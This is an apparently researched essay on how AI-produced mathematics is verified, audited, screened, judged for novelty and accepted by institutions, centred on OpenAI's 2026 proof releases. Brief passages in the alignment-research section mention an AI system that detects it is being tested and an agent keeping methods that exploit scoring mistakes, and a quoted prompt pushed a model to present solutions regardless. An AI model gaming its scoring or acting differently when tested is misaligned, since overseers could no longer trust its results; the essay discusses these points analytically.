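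Errors were found within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* includes a report that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Eigner and colleagues later counted 719 manuscripts, which is consistent with the original 722 minus the three withdrawn. Reports conflict on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited an internal audit.

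Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. The true share with mistakes could be much higher, because this figure counts only the problems found in the first day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

Mathematicians who opened the files found them hard to read. OpenAI had to supply a guide of abstracts about 40 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even that overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University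 called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the ones he saw, which he thought cited other people's work better.

Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports mathematician Melissa Lee's account of a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. He couldn't follow it, and said he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, and the model called it a serious hallucination. Neither verdict shows that a proof is wrong, because a referee can reasonably reject a correct proof that he can't follow, and a language model can make mistakes in checking a proof as well as in writing one.

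### An estimate of the reading time

Nobody has published how many hours it would take to referee the whole release, so the figures here are rough estimates. They assume that 42% of the 719 manuscripts, or 302, have a Lean version of their main result, and that an expert needs four hours for each of these to compare the formal statement with the claim. The other 417 need a full reading, which takes very different amounts of time depending on length and difficulty, so the table gives three possible averages. It counts a working year as 1,800 hours.

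| Assumed hours per full reading | Total hours for the release | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,400 | 3 |
| 40 | 17,900 | 10 |
| 100 | 42,900 | 24 |

These totals are for one reader per manuscript. In the middle case, about 180 referees, each giving 100 hours, could finish in a year if they were spread across the right specialities.

The model's work was short by comparison. If all 4,000 attempts took three hours each, they came to 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, but OpenAI could run many of them at once. So whether checking takes less time than finding depends on who does the finding. Reading a solution for 40 hours is much faster than the years a mathematician might have spent on one of these problems, but much slower than a three-hour attempt by the model.

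Experts could save time by first reading any manuscript that supplies a construction used in others. An error in that construction also invalidates the manuscripts that rely on it, as the withdrawals showed. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have begun by announcing only the manuscripts that Lean had verified.

#### What the unpublished attempts would reveal

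OpenAI released the results it judged significant. Sutherland wants it to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. One reason to publish them is that the reliability of the released proofs depends on how many wrong proofs OpenAI had to filter out.

Suppose the model had returned a claimed proof for all 4,000 problems and 350 were correct. If OpenAI's internal review had accepted all the correct proofs and 2% of the wrong ones, 73 wrong proofs would have got through, making up 17% of those accepted. If it had accepted only 0.5% of the wrong ones, about 18 would have got through, or 5% of those accepted. The real numbers may be very different, since a model can also report that it has failed, and readers can't work them out from the published manuscripts alone.

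### The audit of ten earlier proofs

Human readers have examined a smaller set of results more closely. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results on long-standing open problems. A model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised the main results in Lean.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) collects 18 assessments of individual chapters, written in the first four weeks. No confirmed error in a main result remained. The Lean versions already gave good reason to expect this, provided their statements match those in the audited paper. The audit is more informative about how much of a proof a careful reader manages to check.

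Readers often checked only part of a chapter. One reader of the first chapter recalculated its central constant and got the same value, about 0.6044, but did not claim to have rederived all the supporting estimates. The eighth chapter proves an upper limit on the volume of certain convex shapes. One reader asked for minor revisions, and another asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed to check. Neither found a mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore class the chapter as incompletely verified and decline to average the two recommendations into one score.

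Readers can also reject something correct. Early auditors of the sixth chapter, on quantum games played many times in parallel, reported that a condition was the wrong way round. The condition concerned the average probability of losing, which the manuscript marked with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the auditors read a condition about winning. Their objection was reasonable for the altered formula and could have supported a counterexample to it. They withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

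Later research supported some of the results in a different way. The seventh chapter concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in n dimensions. It proves that finding a grid point close to a given target is computationally hard, even if the point found may be up to n^(1/400) times as far away as the closest one. In a million dimensions, that factor is only about 1.04. Zhao Song later claimed a proof that the task remains hard for factors up to nearly n^(1/8), or about 5.6 in a million dimensions. Any method that got within a factor of 1.04 would also get within 5.6, so if both theorems use the same definitions and assumptions, a mathematician who has checked the stronger one can accept OpenAI's without reading its proof.

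The fourth chapter has less support of this kind. It refutes a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes with an infinite family of counterexamples. Another researcher, working independently with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found one counterexample pair. That is enough to refute the conjecture, but it doesn't confirm that the infinite family exists.

The audit is a limited measure of reliability. Sienicki and Sienicki organised the reviews and wrote some of them, including the withdrawn objection, and they used AI to help write the article. Three of the ten chapters had only one assessment. Even this uneven coverage averaged 1.8 assessments per result, so matching it for the 372 families in October would take about 670 assessments.

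### Finding an error and confirming one

For some questions, a checker can save effort by testing an answer against each clue separately. In web-research tests by Zeng and colleagues, this let GLM-4.5 check an answer with 18 tool calls, compared with about 75 to find one. Another model, K2, saved almost no effort on the more general GAIA questions, using 6.2 calls to find an answer and 5.8 to check it.

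The same experiments show that a model can be better at finding answers than at checking them. When K2 made 16 attempts at each of the harder questions, at least one attempt was right for about 34% of them, but picking the most common answer gave the right one for only about 12%. K2 therefore had no good way to recognise the right answer for nearly two thirds of the questions it had solved.

A reader checking a proof has to find any flawed step herself, and it could be anywhere. But if someone tells her that the sign in a particular line is wrong, she can check that line. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) based an AI screening method on this difference in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They designed it to reduce the number of wrong proofs that experts have to read, and experts still decide which proofs to accept.

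The method has three steps:

1. A language model splits a solution into parts, then those parts into smaller ones, and looks for possible errors at each level.
2. The model examines each proposed error several times. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the solution.
3. The system rejects the solution if the model judges any one error serious often enough. Otherwise the solution goes to an expert.

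The second step matters because a model looking for errors will report many that don't exist. The researchers also limit how many correct solutions the system may reject, since a discarded proof could be the only good one. This is why they call the method "one-sided".

On research-level problems, the model gpt-oss-120b was better at judging single proposed errors than whole solutions. It scored 0.90 on single errors and 0.68 on whole solutions, where a judge who guesses scores 0.5 and one who always ranks bad items as more suspect than good ones scores 1.

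Then they compared the full method with a simpler one, in which the same model votes 16 times on the whole solution. The test problems had known answers, which the system could not see. The researchers deliberately chose fairly weak models, to imitate a future in which the problems are too hard for the checker to solve. This table gives the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the right ones:

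| Test set | Voting on whole solutions | Checking proposed errors | Checking proposed errors, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (student competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average across the tests, the method cut the number of wrong solutions that people had to read by 46%, and by 57% with the extra training. These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers chose the rejection cut-off using the same solutions on which they measured the result.

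The research problems matter most here, and on those the trained system still passed 37.7% of the wrong solutions. Suppose one candidate in 20 is right. An expert with no screening reads 20 candidates for each right one she finds. With the voting method she reads about 13.8, and with the trained system about 8.5. The trained system saves her a lot of time, but only about 12% of the candidates it passes are right, so passing is not enough reason to accept a result.

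#### Errors in papers whose conclusions survive

Nie and colleagues also tried the method with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. It found mathematical mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after revision.

This is compatible with the favourable audit of the August results, which concerned errors in the main theorems. A long proof can contain a false intermediate statement that its author can fix without losing the theorem. Until the author fixes it, the statement may mislead mathematicians who use it in their own work.

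In another case, the method found a mistake in a proof in a draft on the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory. The people working on the draft had missed it, and so had other AI systems in 12 rounds of review. This is a reason not to count each AI review as independent evidence.

Finding no error in a solution is stronger evidence that it is correct the more often the same search catches real errors. The trained system missed more than a third of the wrong research-level solutions, so readers should be only slightly more confident in a solution after the system finds no error in it.

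### Whether a result is new

An expert can confirm that every step of a proof is correct and still be wrong to call it a discovery. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, objected immediately. According to The Decoder, he explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

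Checking the proofs in those papers would not have exposed the mistake, because the false part of the claim was about the literature. GPT-5's search was still useful, since old results can be hard to find when they are scattered across journals or use unfamiliar terms. The mathematician Terence Tao considers this kind of search one of the most immediate uses of AI in mathematics.

A claim that a result is new is easy to refute but hard to establish. One earlier paper with the same theorem refutes it, and anyone can confirm the match by comparing the two statements. If a search finds no such paper, the theorem may be new, or the search may have used the wrong words. The A-Lab's chemists had a similar problem when their robots made compounds that were missing from one database but that other chemists had known about for years.

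Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems, and only 38% came with a description of any method for checking novelty. They warn that this figure is only indicative, because two people who classified the same systems agreed less often about novelty than about whether a system's code had been released.

A new theorem can also be proved with old methods. Reviewers of the fifth of OpenAI's August results thought its proofs were very likely correct, but pointed out that the general techniques already existed and only their application was new. They wanted the paper to state this, which is a matter of credit that Lean cannot check.

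Experts may disagree about a result's importance even when they agree on everything else about it. When Buzzard judged that seven of 30 manuscripts were relevant, he was judging what number theorists want to know. Some questions in the October release were so specific that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected that the model had posed them itself. A system that chooses its own questions can produce any number of theorems that are new and correct but that nobody needs.

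### Research with no agreed test

Mathematicians agree on what a correct proof is, but in much other research the only test available is an expert's judgement. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' results.

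Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. The judges were also unusual because they had already worked on the same questions. That made them quick to spot a weak answer, though it may also have made them prefer their own approach. Most AI-written papers will reach readers who haven't spent months on the problem and who may accept work that these judges would have rejected.

#### Leike's case for alignment research

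The disagreement about whether experts can judge such work matters in alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, because some researchers hope to hand much of that research to AI. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued for this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). His case depends on the claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it.

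Leike thinks that checking work is easier than doing it in most human activities. For example, it is easier to see who won a game than to play it well, and easier to compare two smartphones than to build a better one. He admits that academic peer review is notoriously noisy, but says that reviewing a paper still takes much less effort than writing it. If alignment research is similar, people could judge proposals from AI systems and keep the good ones. He also expects AI to help by pointing out flaws that people would miss.

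The results of Nie and colleagues support that last expectation, since a model that was poor at judging whole solutions was much better at judging particular objections. The comparison with peer review is weaker, because a review takes less effort than a paper but can still reach the wrong verdict. Noisy reviews are a serious problem if a false pass could lead people to trust a dangerous system. Smartphones are also a poor guide, because buyers find out within weeks if the battery is bad, whereas a flaw in an alignment method might show only after people had come to rely on it.

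#### Empirical and conceptual work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), separates two kinds of work that Leike treats together. Empirical alignment research consists of repeatable experiments on AI systems. Conceptual alignment research deals with questions that no current experiment settles, such as whether a method that works on today's models would still work on a system that detected it was being tested. Carlsmith thinks conceptual work is much harder to evaluate because it has neither experimental feedback nor the formal rules that mathematicians can rely on. Experts disagree about much of the existing conceptual work.

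At the most measurable end, a program can score the research. One such problem is to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, as a small-scale imitation of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of test questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 80% correctly if it learned from the right answers. If it reaches 75% after learning from the weak model's flawed labels, it has recovered three quarters of the difference:

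(75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75

An AI agent can try hundreds of training methods and keep those that raise the score, much as AlphaEvolve keeps programs that find better constructions. But it can also keep methods that exploit mistakes in the scoring, so somebody has to test the winning method on new questions.

Computing the score requires the right answers, but the method is meant for situations in which people don't have them. Whether a high score on questions with known answers predicts success in those situations is a conceptual question. So even a perfectly measured result depends on an argument that experts have to judge by reading it.

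Carlsmith suggests that researchers test methods of evaluation on subjects where they know the answers, then apply the best ones to harder, conceptual questions. The screening of proofs by Nie and colleagues is an example of the first step. The second step would be difficult. Nie and colleagues needed solutions already known to be right to set the cut-off for rejection and to measure how many good solutions the system rejected. To do the same for conceptual alignment research, experts would first have to agree on a collection of sound arguments, and they have not done so.

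## What a passed check does not explain

The first few odd numbers add up to square numbers: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A proof assistant can confirm that this pattern continues forever, using the identity n^2 + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)^2. A person who arranges dots in a square can also see why. To enlarge a square with n dots on each side, she adds n dots along one edge, n along an adjacent edge and 1 in the corner between them, which makes 2n + 1, the next odd number. She can then try the same idea on a cube. Enlarging a cube takes 3n^2 + 3n + 1 more dots, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 should equal 4^3, and both are 64.

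A result can give people knowledge that it is true, an explanation of why it is true, and a method they can use on other problems. The argument for accepting checked results supports only the first of these. A proof assistant accepts every valid proof of a theorem, whether the proof is illuminating or obscure. A reader can therefore ignore how somebody found the proof, as Duede argued for opaque networks, but she has to get the ideas in it from the proof itself, if she can read it.

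### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians and philosophers argued about this after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving neighbouring countries the same colour. They showed that a smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer ran for more than a thousand hours to confirm that such a map could contain none of them, so no such map exists.

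Nobody could check all these cases by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had until then expected to be able to survey a proof, meaning to read it through and be convinced. He argued that accepting the computer's part meant relying on something like an experiment, which changed what "proof" meant. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius named Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way, then starts to settle hard steps by announcing that he has checked them, and the Martians begin to write "Simon says" in their proofs. Tymoczko thought that people have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but that the two appeals have the same form.

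Tymoczko was asking what kind of evidence a computer provides. The mathematician William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt about the theorem. He compared them to a beginner who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then finds she didn't really want the list. A later result fits his view. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that the proof assistant Coq could check in full, which removed most of the remaining doubt but did not make the thousands of cases any more enlightening.

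Thurston also wrote that within a specialised field, one mathematician can often explain an important new proof to another in minutes, or to an audience in an hour, while the paper takes hours or days to read. Experts read the paper mainly for the thoughts "between the lines", because once they have the idea they could often write out the details themselves. He listed seven ways of thinking about a derivative, such as the slope of a line or a speed, and warned that the differences between them start to disappear when somebody translates them into formal definitions.

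*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote the essay without its context. Thurston was answering an article in which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn criticised speculative mathematics. One of their examples was Thurston's work on the shapes of three-dimensional spaces, for which he never published a full proof. So he was defending understanding that came without a complete proof, whereas a machine-checked AI proof may be complete but give nobody any understanding. Jaffe and Quinn replied, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, that Thurston could manage with informal explanations because he was exceptionally able, and that he should be careful about assuming others could do the same. A full written proof can help others understand, provided they can read it.

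### Reactions to the Navier–Stokes text

Many of the mathematicians who opened OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper got nothing useful from reading it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that few of them thought the theorem was wrong, because the Lean code had compiled. But James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research and took part in the AlphaEvolve experiments, said the paper "is not written for humans". He complained that it doesn't show which parts are important, which are routine, or how the idea might apply elsewhere. He thought it could still help the field after serious rewriting.

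Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working towards a solution with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, called the paper terribly written. He was in a public dispute with OpenAI, but he said his own preliminary results, published with heavy use of AI, were not well written either, because everyone had rushed, though their introduction contained the key ideas. Haste may explain part of the problem.

Buckmaster also told NPR that he had hoped the problem would yield tools for understanding complicated flows, which might lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. The theorem establishes only that some smooth force can make some flow blow up, so anyone who wants those tools has to find them in the proof.

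### How checking used to produce understanding

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) explains why people now more often confirm a proof without understanding it. When they could confirm a proof only by reading it, they had to work through the argument, and some of them came to understand it. A proof assistant confirms the result without anyone doing that work.

Chuma and colleagues call a result "verified but rootless" if it has passed a check but nobody can follow how it was reached, or understands it well enough to extend it, teach it or judge what it is for. A proof that a program can check may still be no use to a person. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, solved one olympiad problem in more than a hundred steps, and its creators described many of them as extremely tedious to read. Chuma and colleagues even suggest that a verified proof may be in a worse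 position than one that is only persuasive, because people who doubt a claim have a reason to study it.

One of their examples is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which somebody found with the AI model Fable in July 2026. The conjecture concerns maps that move every point of a space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a polynomial map undoes the original.

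A brief calculation confirms the counterexample, but the cancellation that makes it work looks like an enormous coincidence. A map of degree seven in three dimensions has three formulas with up to 120 coefficients each, so there are 360 numbers to choose. The determinant can have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them have to be 0. Terence Tao's "digestion" of the example builds the map by multiplying simpler polynomials, which makes most of the cancellation unsurprising. He noted that one coincidence still lacked a fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

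Tao has also observed that AI solutions often lead to less activity than human ones. The person who prompted the system can't answer questions or give talks about the result, so there are fewer seminars and collaborations, and fewer newcomers join the field. This is an experienced mathematician's impression, not a measurement. The Jacobian counterexample did attract attention, with tens of sequel papers within a week, but people also wrote many of those with AI help.

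The mechanism that Chuma and colleagues describe is plausible, but reading a proof has never guaranteed understanding. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* notes that a mathematician can check every line and learn only that the result holds. People can also fail to pass on what they know. Thurston recalled that mathematicians began leaving the study of foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, within a couple of years of his main theorem, because his papers left out the background that newcomers needed. As a remedy, Chuma and colleagues propose computer memory that records how a result depends on its parts. Two of the four authors work for the company that sells a version of this memory, but their account of the problem doesn't depend on the product.

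#### Verified and understood findings

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* distinguishes verified findings from understood ones, and by that distinction the Navier–Stokes theorem was at first only verified. For a finding to be understood, the scientific community must also keep the skills to explain and challenge it without depending on a particular AI system. The four-colour theorem came closer to this than many AI proofs do, because Appel and Haken had designed the overall strategy, so mathematicians could understand both it and the program that went through the cases.

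The paper proposes four rules for findings that nobody understands yet:

- A paper that reports an AI result states whether any person can explain why it holds.
- An argument that relies on an unexplained result says so.
- Funders pay for the work of explaining, and institutions give credit for it.
- This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly, that many others depend on, or that affect decisions about what research is for.

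The first rule is easier to enforce than a rule about how researchers use AI in private. If an author claims to understand a result, colleagues can ask for an explanation, which is likely to reveal a false claim.

### Thompson's circuit

Without an explanation, it can also be hard to know where a result applies. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that could tell an electrical signal of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. He used a chip whose connections a computer can rewrite. A program loaded designs onto the chip, scored how well each one distinguished the two signals, and combined and altered the best ones.

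Thompson limited the designs to 100 of the chip's cells and gave them no clock, the regular pulse that engineers normally use to time a signal. The cells react in billionths of a second, much faster than the signals change, so it was hard to see how so few of them could do the job. After several thousand generations, one design did it very well.

Fewer than 40 of the 100 cells affected how well the circuit worked. A few of these had no connection that should have let them influence the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them. The design apparently relied on physical effects on the chip that digital engineers normally ignore. It was less accurate on another part of the same chip, and it was reliable only within about the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved.

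The test was valid, because Thompson's circuit did separate the signals on that chip. The search had not exploited a mistake in its evaluator. But passing the test did not establish that the design would work on every chip of the same model. An engineer who understands an ordinary circuit knows which properties of the chip it relies on and can check whether another chip has them. Thompson could only test more widely. He later evolved circuits on several chips at different temperatures, which made them more robust but left their behavior in untested conditions uncertain.

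The same applies to a drug that patients take for longer than its trial lasted. A good explanation of how the drug works can't replace a longer trial, but it suggests which harms to look for. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* argues that understanding is valuable partly because it helps people anticipate failures and find their causes.

### Exact limits and useful mysteries

Thompson's difficulty doesn't arise for a theorem. Its statement lists the conditions under which it holds, and it holds in every case that meets them. The Navier–Stokes theorem concerns a fluid in unlimited space with a smooth outside force. As *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out, it leaves the cases without a force untouched and does not concern fluids that flow along walls. Nobody has to guess whether it covers water in a pipe. (A physicist does have to extrapolate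 to apply it to real water, which consists of molecules and does not obey the equations exactly at the smallest scales.)

These exact limits help most when a mathematician's problem falls inside them. If she wants to know whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, she has to find out why OpenAI's theorem includes one. The proof might require the force or use it only for convenience. Lean can show that the existing proof fails without the force, but not whether another proof would succeed.

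People can also use a correct result before anyone can explain it. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully knowing how the drugs work, and they still prescribe lithium that way. A harmful dose of lithium is not much larger than a helpful one, so doctors regularly measure its level in the patient's blood. Such monitoring can partly make up for a missing explanation when it detects trouble early enough.

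Mathematicians also use theorems whose proofs they haven't read, a practice that Thurston described learning as a graduate student. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that two early papers on the Navier–Stokes theorem took it as stated without checking the proof. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* argues that trusting a human expert is different, because somebody in the community still understands the result and can answer questions about it. That difference matters much more to a mathematician who needs to adapt the proof of a Lean-checked theorem than to one who only needs to know that the theorem is true.

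### Ideas taken from the AI proofs

People can accept a proof before they can explain it, and for some AI proofs the explanation has come quickly. In April 2026 Liam Price submitted a solution to Erdős problem 1196 that he had produced with GPT-5.4 Pro. Nat Sothanaphan and Jared Lichtman rewrote it so that people could follow it. In May, as Chuma and colleagues recount, a group that included Price, Lichtman and Tao expanded the main idea into a method that also gave a cleaner proof of another Erdős conjecture.

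The Navier–Stokes proof has taken longer. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University began a two-part account of it in September 2026 with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*. In the November sequel, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, they say they want to make the argument readable and claim no original mathematical contribution.

Their introduction provides much of what Gómez-Serrano had found missing. The proof starts from a collapsing, swirling flow that speeds up without limit but doesn't quite satisfy the equations, because it lacks some of the momentum transport they require. The proof adds brief, rapid oscillations to supply it. The velocity in such an oscillation averages to zero, but transport depends on products of velocities, which need not average to zero. For example, cos x averages to 0 over a full cycle, while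 cos^2 x averages to 1/2. Further corrections shrink the remaining error until it is smooth enough to count as an outside force.

The theorem includes a force because the corrections leave an error, and the force is that error. A mathematician who wants to remove the force now knows that she has to cancel that error completely.

Lei and Ren also changed some steps. They match all the missing transport at once, whereas OpenAI's proof first matches only the leading part. They point out that in a simplified version of the flow, a condition the oscillations need is a known condition for a swirling column of fluid to be unstable, which connects the proof to older research. But the second part alone is more than 100 pages long, so it is mainly useful to specialists.

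OpenAI also produced a blow-up proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. In October, Zheng (2026) reorganised and expanded that proof in *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing*. The proof adds finer and finer layers of oscillation to a smooth flow, each of which helps to amplify the next, and corrects each error exactly, so the resulting flow needs no outside force. Zheng notes that the argument gives a latest possible time for the blow-up but neither the exact time nor the place, and that it doesn't show that a slightly different starting flow would also blow up.

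In the same month, Zheng applied a similar strategy to a different equation, which describes fluid moving through a porous material. Earlier blow-up constructions for this equation needed an outside force. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (Zheng, 2026) removes the force by putting a tiny amount of each oscillation into the starting state and then correcting the error exactly, an approach Zheng credits to the Euler construction. The proof also needed a new identity relating the growth of each layer to the pressure around it. If the proof is right, it is the clearest case so far of a mathematician applying a method from one of these AI proofs to another problem. Zheng had already co-written a blow-up proof for a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations, so he had far more background than most readers.

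## How institutions decide whether to accept an AI result

Zheng could borrow a method from an AI proof without asking anyone to rule on whether the proof was correct, but a drug regulator, prize committee or journal has to reach a verdict that other people will rely on. Some institutions judge only the result. Others also ask how it was found, which can reveal how many attempts failed or whose ideas the work used.

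### Drug regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug if there is good evidence that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The standard is the same whether the molecule came from a chemist, a plant or an AI system.

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI in drug development. It covers AI that produces evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective or properly made. It excludes drug discovery and uses that don't affect patients or the reliability of the evidence, such as drafting documents. The guidance therefore doesn't apply to how Insilico's software chose the protein that rentosertib blocks, but it would apply if Insilico used AI to select patients for a trial or to measure the scarring on their lung scans. The FDA issued the draft for public comment, and even final FDA guidance does not legally bind companies.

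For AI within its scope, the draft's two criteria are how much a decision depends on the AI model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. The company wants a model to predict which trial patients are at low risk and can go home instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The decision depends on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone, so the company needs strong evidence that the model works. In the other example, a model checks how full each vial of a medicine is. The company also measures a sample of vials by another method, so the decision depends less on the model.

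The FDA focuses much more on how a drug was tested than on how it was found. It expects a company to choose its main analysis before seeing the results, and to submit the drug's unfavourable studies along with the favourable ones.

This works only because the check is demanding. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug passes about one trial in 40 by chance. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter their final trials and 100 of them work. If a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time, 90 working drugs and about 23 useless ones will pass a single trial. Requiring two independent trials, as the FDA has traditionally done, leaves 81 working drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless drug. With only one trial, it would matter much more whether the company's AI proposes good molecules.

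### The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute does not take submissions for its Millennium Prizes. It considers a solution only if it was published at least two years earlier, in a refereed journal of worldwide repute or another outlet that the institute's advisers approve, and if mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it. Experts appointed by the institute then examine the solution.

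These conditions apply however the solution was found, and a Lean check cannot replace any of them. The wait gives readers time to find errors that the referees missed. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years writing out the details. The institute awarded him the prize in 2010, but he declined it.

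If a journal had published OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper on the day of the announcement, the two-year waiting period for the prize would still run until September 2028. OpenAI says it has proved statements C and D of the official problem description, but The Next Web reports that the company does not intend to claim the prize. Proving any one of the description's four statements settles the problem. A proof of A or B would show that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth, while a proof of C or D would show that some smooth flow with a smooth outside force does not. A proof of C or D can therefore meet the terms of the prize and leave open whether a flow with no outside force always stays smooth.

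### The Fields medallists' statement

Many mathematicians objected to the way AI companies were treating such problems. On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a joint statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the signatories ranged from Pierre Deligne, who won in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won in 2026. Ten days later, 27 had signed, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite*.

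The medallists objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding; they did not say the proofs were wrong. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their objection that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, pick out the new methods or cite earlier work. They also warned that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas.

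A company that tests its model on an open problem only needs to know whether the solution is correct, but mathematicians value many of these problems because people who try to solve them tend to develop useful methods. The statement calls for urgent discussion but does not propose a rule for accepting AI proofs.

### What AGMAI asks companies to disclose

A smaller group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), has proposed detailed rules. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead and invited others to join. The AGMAI website lists nine members, who are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical and legal support, and that members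 have accepted no limits on what they say in public beyond ordinary confidentiality. He also thinks it would be naive to expect AI companies not to use the group's words for public relations.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 29 September and drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rest of its advice is for companies that continue. If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, she should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands the result yet, the company should disclose much more.

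#### Prompts, cost and failed attempts

AGMAI wants the name of the model, the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. Prompts can show how much of the solution a person supplied, and sometimes how cautious a reader should be. A line in OpenAI's October prompt, quoted in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, told the model it was meant to present a full solution even if the problem was "open". That instruction may make the model less likely to report failure and more likely to give a wrong proof. Outsiders can't run the prompt to test this while the model is unreleased.

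The company should also publish how long the work took, its estimated cost, how the company came to use AI on the problem, and, when it releases many results at once, how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. The cost means little without the number of failures. OpenAI said that each of its ten August results had cost less than $2,000, but the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The total was at most $20,000 if the model solved all ten problems it tried, but about $2 million, or $200,000 per solution, if it tried 1,000 at that price. The number of failures would also help readers judge the proofs that have no Lean versions.

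#### Lean files and repositories

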